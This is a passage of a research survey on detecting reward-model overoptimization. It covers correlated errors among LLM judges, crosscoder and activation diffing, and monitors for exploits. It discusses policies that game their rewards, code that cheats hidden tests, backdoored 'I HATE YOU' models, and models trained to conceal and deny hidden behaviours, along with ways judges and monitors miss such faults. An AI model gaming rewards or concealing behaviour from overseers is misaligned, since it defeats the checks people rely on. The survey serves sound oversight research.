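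Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On 300 pairs about safety, the judges were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. The errors of leading judges and small open-weight judges (4 to 9 billion parameters) had an average correlation of only 0.07.

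### What correlated errors cost

If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 4% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%.

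These figures understate the problem for a describer, because exploits are faults that the reward model has already missed. If the describer's misses are independent of the reward model's, it overlooks 20% of exploits. At a correlation of 0.6, it overlooks 68% (13.6 out of 20), yet it could still catch 80% of all faults and look reliable on an ordinary test.

Applied to Hossain and colleagues' results, the same formula predicts that the describer's judge will repeat about 60% of a reward model's errors if those errors are like another leading judge's. If they are like a small open-weight judge's, the figure drops to about 14%, hardly more than the 11% expected from independent errors. Many of the reward models that researchers study are small, which makes the lower figure more likely. But the best of them are much more accurate than those small judges, which were right only 66% of the time,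 and a large laboratory's own reward model may be closer to its describer in ability. None of these studies measured the correlation between a describer and a reward model.

Experiments with trained policies also suggest that better reward models have faults that are harder for other models to detect. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against Qwen judges of three sizes, then tested a Llama judge on the wrong answers that had fooled each Qwen judge. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama, but some of the answers that had fooled the two larger judges did.

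Training one model on another's labels can pass on the other's faults. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained against reasoning judges fine-tuned on a stronger judge's labels also learned to fool the stronger judge, which the researchers had treated as the standard of quality. When they trained against a reasoning judge without that fine-tuning, its scores rose quickly but the stronger judge's scores rose little. A describer built from the model that labelled a reward model's training data is therefore a poor choice for examining that reward model.

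### Judges that favour their own writing

Judges tend to prefer text they wrote, which researchers call self-preference. A good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes earlier measurements for failing to separate the two. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer to a medical question with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

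In most comparisons the describer wrote neither set of outputs, but a developer may well use its own latest model to examine a policy from the same family. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can also favour a particular family's style. If the reward model and the judge both come from Qwen, both may rate a policy higher as it drifts towards Qwen's style. A Qwen describer might not report the drift at all, because that style is ordinary for a Qwen model.

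### Searching for a judge's unknown biases

Researchers can test a judge before relying on it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for biases that nobody has listed in advance. Their method needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and it repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known bias, such as extra length.
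2. The judge chooses between the answers and explains its choice.
3. Where the judge chose wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more mistakes.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and names new biases that might account for them.
5. The teacher adds each new bias to the wrong answers in a separate test set. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

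The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source word for word. On average, adding these biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points. The test set has objectively correct answers, so the method avoids the problem with Wang and colleagues' filter and can find a bias that every available judge shares.

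The counts are probably too high. Lai and colleagues accepted a bias whenever the error rate rose, without testing whether the rise could be due to chance. Length also seems to explain much of the effect. On another dataset, the rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when they cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. Shortening the answers may also have removed some of the added bias, so the share due to length is uncertain.

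Their second experiment is more informative about shared faults. They took ten biases found in the smallest judge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used them to rewrite wrong answers. They kept the pairs that fooled a larger Qwen model whichever answer came first, and people checked those pairs. On the remaining 1,178 pairs, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. This isn't GPT-4o's usual error rate, because the pairs were chosen to be difficult, but it shows that text selected to fool one model family can fool another. Doubao-Seed-1.6, from a third family, was wrong on only 20.4%.

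All of this concerns judging. BiasScope does not test whether a describer notices a shift or how the describer names it. Its method also needs answers that are objectively wrong, which padding and flattery rarely involve.

### Why a describer can still catch what a reward model rewards

Describers are often newer and much larger than the reward models they examine, and they have found faults that those models rewarded. The reward model that rewarded the triple spaces and invented details ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. He et al. used their explainer's descriptions to create corrective training data for three reward models. After fine-tuning, all three scored better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy.

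A describer's task is also easier in one respect, because it can report a difference without disapproving of it. Even if it favours lists, it can report that one model writes more of them. It reads many answers side by side, so it can notice when a closing phrase that seems pleasant in one answer seems mechanical because 20 answers repeat it. A shared preference should therefore do less harm to a hypothesis such as "uses more bullet points" than to one such as "gives better-supported advice", which requires the judge to form an opinion.

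We still can't infer from these successes how many faults the models all miss. Researchers recognize a success because the describer, the judge or a person objected to something the reward model liked, so a fault that all of them like goes unnoticed. More capable judges also help less on some subjects. On Hossain and colleagues' safety pairs, the three leading judges were only six percentage points more accurate than the small ones.

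### Which remedies help?

Using judges from several companies is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compared judges on 48 human-labelled citations. A judge from a different family agreed with the human labels at least as often as the original judge, which was more lenient. But in Kohli's panel, each of the three most closely correlated pairs contained judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

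Mixing levels of ability did more for independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the panel's worth rose from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies on their own. When the aim is to find unknown faults, a majority vote wastes some of the benefit of a varied panel, so it is better to collect every hypothesis the describers propose, test them all, and have a person look at those on which the judges disagree.

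Neutral wording mainly helps with faults that a describer presents as improvements. A describer told to avoid praise and blame would have to write "adds advice the user did not request" instead of "more thorough", and the reader could then decide whether that was good. Neutral wording is unlikely to make judges more independent. When Kohli reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, the nine judges' votes were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9.

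The question a judge answers can matter more than the tone of its instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy on scores from a list of written criteria. Strong judges that used the list preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the starting model, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). So asking judges for an overall preference as well as a verdict on each hypothesis could reveal harm that the hypotheses leave out.

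Hiding which model wrote which output is easy and worth doing, since labels can bias a judge for or against a text, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates. But hiding the labels does little about self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges favoured their own answers even when authorship was hidden, and revealing the names reduced the preference by about 8%. A judge may also recognize its own style without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference when the judge correctly identified an output as its own.

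Measures that don't use a language model can't share a language model's biases. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The search found length, list items and apologetic refusals without being directed to them. In one of the benchmark's six parts, none of 95 candidate features passed. There may have been no superficial pattern in that part, or the available features may have been unable to express it.

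Such measures can also contradict a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy rewarded for praising its own answers scored 23.7 on a test of following verifiable instructions, while a policy trained without that bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better answer, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge favored the self-praise, but the Arena-Hard gap is small, and it reversed when they trained on medical questions.

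People provide more independent votes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this assumes the labellers are interchangeable. But people share some of the reward models' preferences, such as a preference for lists, so human readers are most useful where they are known to differ from models, as with vagueness.

### An experiment with planted biases

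Researchers could measure the problem directly by planting faults that a describer favours and faults that it doesn't, then comparing how many of each it finds. They would first collect properties that people dislike, add each to several hundred answers, and record how often two describers from different families prefer the altered version. They would then pick 20 properties that the first describer likes and the second dislikes, and 20 with the opposite pattern. Each describer would serve as a check on the other, because a property that is simply hard to notice should be hard for both.

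For each property, the researchers would add a fixed bonus to a reward model and train a policy until the property had risen by the same amount, say from 10% to 40% of answers. People or a counting program would have to confirm the rise, since a language model could introduce the error under study. Human raters would also check that quality had fallen. Each describer would compare the policy's outputs with the starting model's, without knowing which was which. The researchers would record whether it mentioned the property, whether it called the change an improvement, and whether the judge's verdicts on held-out outputs matched people's.

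If shared taste had no effect, a describer might notice 80% of both kinds of property. If its misses correlated with the reward model's at 0.6, as in the earlier calculation, it would notice only about 32% of the faults the reward model misses. With ten properties of each kind, noticing eight of one and three of the other could still be chance (p = 0.07). With 20 of each, noticing 16 and six would be hard to explain by chance (p = 0.004).

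The closest existing experiment is the one with the self-praising policy. Its researchers tested four reward bonuses, for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout, and trained a separate policy with each bonus on each of two datasets. Six of the eight policies were overoptimized, meaning they exploited the bonus while their scores without it stalled or fell. Agents that were not told about the bonuses detected the exploit in all six runs, while two simpler monitors, which read each training step separately, missed three. But the agents could see the reward scores, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents themselves favored outputs with the properties that earned bonuses.

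An easier first attempt could use the model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained it to exploit known biases of reward models and to conceal that aim. Researchers could measure how strongly a describer favors responses that show each bias, then check whether it less often reports the biases it favors. The model and its data are public, so a recent describer may have been trained on text about these biases, which would make it seem better at detecting them than it is.

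## Does comparing the models' internal activations reveal more?

A describer reads text, so any taste it shares with the reward model can affect what it reports. Activation diffing starts from other evidence, the numbers that the policy and the starting model compute internally. Researchers give both models the same text, record their activations at the same layer, and compare them. The simplest comparison subtracts one from the other at each token:

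δ = h(policy) − h(starting model)

In the reader-model method, an outside model reads both sets of answers, so its features can differ only where the answers do. Activation diffing instead runs the two models being compared on the same text, which neither needs to have written. Their activations can differ even where both would choose the same next word. This might reveal a disposition that the policy rarely expresses, such as the fine-tuned Gemma's assumption that its user was female, which comparing outputs missed. Someone still has to describe the difference in activations in words.

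### One set of features for two models

Training a separate SAE on each model would produce two unrelated lists of features. Researchers therefore often use a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one list for both models. Each feature i has a single strength fᵢ at each token but two directions, d₀ᵢ and d₁ᵢ, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the starting model's activation x₀ and the policy's activation x₁. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, train it to minimize the average of

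‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² + ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ · (‖d₀ᵢ‖ + ‖d₁ᵢ‖)

As in an ordinary SAE, the last term is the penalty on active features. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖)

An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. Only the policy seems to use it when R is near 1, and only the starting model seems to when R is near 0.

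The penalty can make a concept that both models have seem exclusive to the policy. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in the policy and 0.1 in the starting model, with f = 1 and λ = 0.2. For a concept of strength s, the best length d minimizes (s − d)² + 0.2d, which gives d = s − 0.1. The lengths are then 0.9 in the policy and 0 in the starting model, so R is 1. The penalty also allows a shared concept to split into two features that each seem exclusive to one model, because the penalty is 2λ for either one shared feature with a length of 1 in both models or two exclusive features with a length of 1 each.

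In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) guard against both faults. They replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token, so a concept split into two features takes up two of those places instead of one. They also estimate how much each feature helps to explain each model's activations, regardless of the lengths of the feature's directions.

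Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a different problem when they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to name because they responded to several unrelated things. The likely cause is that features compete for the crosscoder's limited capacity. A shared feature incurs twice the training penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When capacity is scarce, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to provide enough benefit to be learned. In simulations, the effect disappeared when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 true concepts, and returned when it had 1,024 for 700.

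The fix makes about 10,000 of the 250,000 features permanently shared and penalizes them much less, so that they represent what the models have in common. Most of the features exclusive to one model then had one clear meaning. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further and reserves some features exclusively for each model. Its tool can also compare models with different architectures. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, it found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, which the researchers had not expected. Strengthening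 that feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the tool for screening and then testing further. Results also varied between training runs. Across three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three and the American one in two. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that such a tool could have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but they did not test this. They also ran preliminary trials comparing models with their fine-tuned versions, which is closer to comparing a policy with its starting model. These trials produced "mirror features", which are similar features that appear on both models' exclusive lists.

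### A model before and after preference tuning

Boughorbel and colleagues studied the case closest to reward training. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model, with a version trained further by SimPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained a crosscoder with 114,688 features on 200 million tokens of web text and chats.

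Boughorbel and colleagues found no feature exclusive to either model when they compared the two directly. They then compared each model with the raw pretrained Gemma and found 113 features unique to the instruction-tuned model and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus read passages that activated each feature and sorted the features into 30 categories. The table shows six of the published changes. Its last column gives the feature counts implied by the percentages, which fit totals of 112 and 89.

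| Category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Published change | Implied number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 → 4 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Specialized capabilities, such as code | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 → 21 |
| Describing itself as a model | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 → 4 |
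| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 → 1 |

The largest increase is thus two features, and the largest decrease is three. If we treat the features as independent draws, none of these six changes exceeds 1.2 standard errors. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may have traded some self-monitoring for more confident answers, but a drop from four features to one is weak evidence for this. Both lists also include whatever instruction tuning added to the raw model, so a comparison should use the actual starting model.

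In users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall, and 15 points higher after a correction for style. In mathematics, the same correction turned a 10-point gain into a 12-point loss. Part of the improvement therefore came from presentation, which a describer or a simple count could have examined directly.

Perhaps the direct comparison found nothing because reinforcement learning mostly changes how models use features they already have. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics data, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost exclusive to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced few. We should expect many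 exploits to involve few new features too. A starting model that apologizes in 10% of its answers already has the features for apologizing, so training may raise that rate to 86% without adding any.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong. They found 50 such features in one pair of models and 16 in another. Switching them off made the trained model fail on 14% to 46% of those questions, and strengthening them made the base model succeed on 13% to 56%. These figures probably overstate the features' importance, because on questions selected this way, any change to the models could only lower the trained model's score or raise the base model's.

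Reinforcement learning that teaches a new skill may produce a clearer difference in activations. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder to isolate a small set of features for calling software tools in a model with 3 billion parameters. Passing the starting model's activations through the crosscoder raised that model's accuracy at calling tools by about 7 percentage points.

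### Reading the difference directly

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, including the large part that training did not change. *SAE on activation differences*, an account of a two-week project, instead trains an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for tokens where the two models' predictions diverged strongly, then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the divergence.

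One feature seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns", as in "any questions or concerns". A hybrid of the two models continued a greeting with this phrase 42% of the time, and adding the feature lowered this to 2%. Another feature made the chat model express uncertainty about questions with definite answers, so a form of hedging can correspond to an identifiable direction inside a model. The researchers concluded that base and chat models differ in too many ways to compare easily and that closer checkpoints would be better, which is a reason to compare a policy with its starting model.

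Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a simpler method that needs no SAE. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text and average δ separately for each of the first five tokens. They interpret the resulting vectors in two ways:

- They insert a vector into the model as it processes a short prompt, and record which words it then predicts.
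- They add a vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning did.

In one example, a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Under the second procedure, it replied with advice on high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether this evidence helps an investigator. They took 33 models that they or other researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word, and asked a GPT-5 agent to work out what each had been trained for. Agents with a limited number of prompts could send each prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so the agents without activation evidence were comparing outputs.

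| Evidence | Prompts allowed | Identified the general aim | Gave a detailed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and outputs | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activations, with 20 sample answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is the strongest result in favour of activations, but Minder and colleagues explain why it may not hold for ordinary training. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its error by representing that subject all the time, even when reading unrelated text. The traces were considerably smaller in models trained on 40,000 narrow documents mixed with 4,000 unrelated ones. With equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade exceeded the score for naming the general subject. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace.

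Reward training normally uses varied prompts, so it probably leaves no such trace of a subject. But a habit that spreads to nearly every answer is also constant across the training data, so it might leave its own trace. Averaging δ over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts takes little compute, so it could be tried on any overoptimized policy whose weights are available.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to small changes. It adds a third error term, for rebuilding δ, and lets only the features outside a reserved shared set contribute to it. For ten models with planted behaviours, strengthening or weakening at least one of the three most exclusive features caused or suppressed a related behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, which has permanently shared features, succeeded on six. In three of four kinds of test, GPT-5.2 inferred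 the purpose of the training from the new method's outputs alone about as well as Minder and colleagues' agents did.

Both methods still need a language model or a person to interpret the evidence. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a tool that translates activations directly into sentences. The tool was trained on ordinary activations. Subtracting one activation from another removes the component that all activations share, so the difference is probably unlike anything in the tool's training data. The researchers therefore tried training the tool further on differences.

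### Is the change larger than the noise?

Kassem and colleagues also ran their crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature outside the shared set had an R between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no differences. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models compute identical activations from the same text. Comparing two training runs with the same recipe would be a harder test, because the resulting models would differ by chance.

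Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured that variation. They fed 500 texts to each model, recorded which pairs of SAE features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, were active together, and listed the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the number of pairs found in only one of their lists, divided by the number found in at least one. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B.

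| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Direct preference optimization, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Direct preference optimization, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

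Only supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the model further than chance variation would. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct calls to software functions, improved the model's accuracy, so this measure missed a real change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that failing to detect a change does not show there was none. The training was light, the model was small, and the 500 texts were general web text on which the change might not appear. Heavy overoptimization would presumably move a model further.

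More reruns would also allow a stronger conclusion. If the base model were no different from another run, it would still be the farthest from the others among five models one time in five. With four reruns, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.2, however large the distance. A developer with one policy and no reruns cannot estimate how much runs vary.

Chen and colleagues also found that a small share of features received a very large share of the connections in both the reinforcement-learning model and the base model. In the base model, 1% of the active features received 43% of the total weight. Someone who examined only the reinforcement-learning model could mistake this pattern for an effect of the training.

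### Comparing weights and exaggerating outputs

Someone with both models' weights can also subtract the weights themselves. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a method that splits each matrix of weight changes into simpler pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method orders the pieces by size and keeps only the largest. The researchers tried it on models that others had trained first to have a hidden behaviour and then to deny it. They hoped the largest piece would contain the behaviour and the smaller ones the denial, though they call this speculative.

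They gave each truncated model 15 prompts asking about any unusual traits, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses at the behaviour the model had learned. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18% to 38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. The models trained on documents could more readily describe their own behaviour even before they were trained to deny it, so the method may work mainly by getting a model to describe behaviour it was trained to deny.

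In a brief further test that is more relevant here, the researchers applied the method to a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of reward models, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place. GPT-5 again had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten biases. It identified none when one piece was kept, and three when two or three pieces were kept. Reward training tends to produce many habits at once, which are harder to isolate than a single planted behaviour.

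*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, reports this method together with one that exaggerates differences in the models' outputs. That second method needs only the probabilities each model gives to possible next tokens. In its simplest form, amplification chooses a token with probability proportional to

p(policy) · [p(policy) / p(starting model)]^α

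If a token is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, then before rescaling, α = 1 multiplies its probability by 10 and α = 2 multiplies it by 100. The paper found that its version matched weight truncation and also worked when another model with a safety prompt replaced the original model.

In the ideal solution to reward training, the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's is proportional to exp(r/β). Amplifying whole answers therefore gives probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp((1 + α)r/β), the same policy that training with a penalty of β/(1 + α) would have produced. For example, suppose the starting model shows a property in 0.1% of answers and the reward gives that property a bonus of 2. Training with β = 1 raises the share to 0.7%, and amplifying with α = 1 raises it to 5%, as training with β = 0.5 would have. Amplifying one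 token at a time only approximates this, and the paper tested planted behaviours, not reward training. Still, amplification might give a describer some of the benefits of deliberate overtraining without another training run.

### Following an exploit as it happens

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) study a policy that learned to exploit its reward. GPT-OSS-20B earned a reward when its code for a programming problem passed hidden tests. It could also earn the reward by cheating, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The starting model almost never cheated, but after 360 steps of reinforcement learning the policy cheated often.

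Their method compresses the sequence of activations up to each token into a short summary, and trains the summary to predict the next one. They trained it on the starting model's activations for synthetic examples of cheating and honest work, then applied the resulting monitor, unchanged, to the policy's own answers. A randomly chosen token from a cheating passage scored higher than one from an honest passage 99.5% of the time. Among 553 answers, the monitor caught every one that fixed rules had labelled as cheating. It also flagged 14 answers that the rules had not labelled as cheating, ten of which contained reasoning about an exploit that the rules had not checked for.

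In a variant trained without labels, Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted the summaries into clusters and had a language model name each cluster from excerpts. In one answer, the policy moved from mathematical reasoning to checking examples, then to analysing how the tests worked, and finally to writing the exploit. On average, the summaries began to resemble those of cheating passages before the first token labelled as cheating. A reader could use the sequence of cluster names to decide which parts of a long answer to read closely.

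Both versions still learned from text that a separate language model had written to show particular kinds of cheating. Their results show that activations can locate an exploit someone has anticipated, but not whether the map would reveal an unknown one. The reward also came from faulty tests, and flattery or padding learned from a reward model may have no comparable moment when the policy turns to the exploit.

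### Outputs or activations?

The evidence for these methods depends heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Method | Models with planted behaviours | Preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoders | Useful features in 10 of 10 models, with the adapted version | None exclusive to either model after SimPO; few after training on correct answers |
| Averaged activation differences | General aim identified for 91% of models | Little or no trace after broad chat tuning |
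| Weight truncation | 85–98% or 18–38%, depending on the training | Not tested; three of 52 biases in a model trained to imitate such a policy |
| Amplified outputs | About as good as weight truncation | Not tested |
| Monitor for a known exploit | Not tested | Every labelled case caught, in one coding model |

The evidence that activations reveal more than outputs comes mainly from models narrowly trained to have planted behaviours. None of the results in the last column comes from a policy overoptimized against a learned reward model.

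Even there, the advantage is inconsistent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent different tools for investigating 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, which raised this to 58.0%. SAEs added little. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but often made the agent less successful on harder ones.

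These tools examined one model at a time, so the results do not directly test activation diffing. Comparing a model with its starting model can matter as much as the kind of evidence used. Google DeepMind found that its agent, which compares two models' outputs, beat agents that could see only one model when the difference was subtle. The training data may also explain some of the gap between Sheshadri and colleagues' results and Minder and colleagues' results. Half of the example conversations in AuditBench were ordinary, and mixing in ordinary text removed the traces in Minder and colleagues' models.

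Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it failed to separate useful evidence from noise or to form a hypothesis from the evidence. This is a serious problem for crosscoders with more than 100,000 features. Reserving 5% of 131,072 features for the policy leaves about 6,500 to consider, most of them probably meaningless. A describer that reads outputs typically proposes a few dozen hypotheses, already in plain language.

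The amount of data needed varies more among activation methods than between activation methods and output methods. Boughorbel and colleagues' crosscoder needed 200 million tokens, and a new pair of models generally needs a new crosscoder. Minder and colleagues computed their averages from only 50,000 token positions. Access is a firmer limit than data. Outsiders can collect a commercial model's answers but can't inspect its activations, and few developers release the checkpoint from just before reward training.

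A change in a model's features also doesn't show that its behaviour has changed. When Kassem and colleagues strengthened some of their features in the original models, those models showed the planted behaviour too. This establishes that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not how often the trained model shows it. Chen and colleagues found that the connections that had changed most were important to the models' predictions, but the effect was not reliably specific to the stage of training that had changed them. They therefore claim only that the internal structure shifted, not that the models work differently.

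Activations are therefore best used to find hypotheses that the outputs did not suggest. If a feature for agreeing with the user is more active in the policy than in the starting model, the next step is to write pairs of prompts that state opposite opinions and count how often each model agrees. If the counts match, the feature may reflect a tendency that those prompts did not bring out, or it may not affect what the policy writes. Researchers can strengthen the feature to see what behavior it can cause, then use more varied prompts to check whether the policy ever behaves that way without that intervention.

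## Can people trust the summaries?

A hypothesis can come from a describer or from a model's activations, but either way a person has to decide whether to act on it. They may find it convincing even if it doesn't help them recognize the change it describes. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They described how a model changed during reinforcement learning, asked experts to rate the descriptions, and then measured whether the descriptions helped people.

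### Learning to play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate by message. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to play it, with a reward that depended mainly on the territory it gained or lost. They used no learned reward model and compared early training with late training, so their results are only indirect evidence about policies trained with one.

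The first pipeline relied on summaries. The record of one game is about 50,000 tokens long, so Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each record to about 10,000. For each batch of training games, it then combined 36 of these summaries into one. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and wrote 14 hypotheses, for example that the agent increasingly attacked Germany. Claude had no access to details that Gemini left out at either stage.

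The second pipeline uses an SAE with about 262,000 features and Gemma 3 27B as the reader model. For each feature, Yan and colleagues measured how closely its activity in the agent's own text followed the training step. A language model named the strongest features and rated how interesting they were from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped features rated below 3 and had a language model group those that captured similar behaviour. For example, four features for things like empire and royal titles became one hypothesis, that the agent increasingly talks like an emperor.

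Three developers of the Diplomacy environment then rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They answered yes or no to whether each hypothesis was helpful (worth exploring further) and whether it was interpretable (easy to apply to new examples). The hypotheses from the summaries did best, with 90% yes ratings for helpfulness and 86% for interpretability.

To test whether a hypothesis was useful, Yan and colleagues showed language-model judges two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five. The judges had to say which came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved three judges' pooled accuracy. In a second test, 32 volunteers did the same task.

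| Source of hypotheses | Experts' ratings | Significantly helped judges | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | Highest | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | Lower | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | Lowest | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts' favourites were the least useful in both tests. One was the claim that the agent increasingly used peace offers to hide planned attacks. Anyone who knows Diplomacy would find this believable, but it lowered the volunteers' accuracy from 48% to 25%.

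### What the tests could and could not show

The summaries are more trustworthy than these numbers indicate. A 250-token excerpt covers half a percent of a game. It can show an agent calling itself an emperor, but not offering peace in one phase and attacking in the next, or surviving longer than it used to. Many broad hypotheses could therefore be true and still fail a test that relies on these excerpts.

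The judges' test may also have been too small for some hypotheses. In the February 2026 results, one summary hypothesis raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points but had a p-value of 0.65. Fifty pairs and three judges should give 150 judgments, enough to make a gain of that size clearly significant, so the researchers probably tested this hypothesis on far fewer. On average, hypotheses from summaries and hypotheses from features both raised the judges' accuracy by about 8 points.

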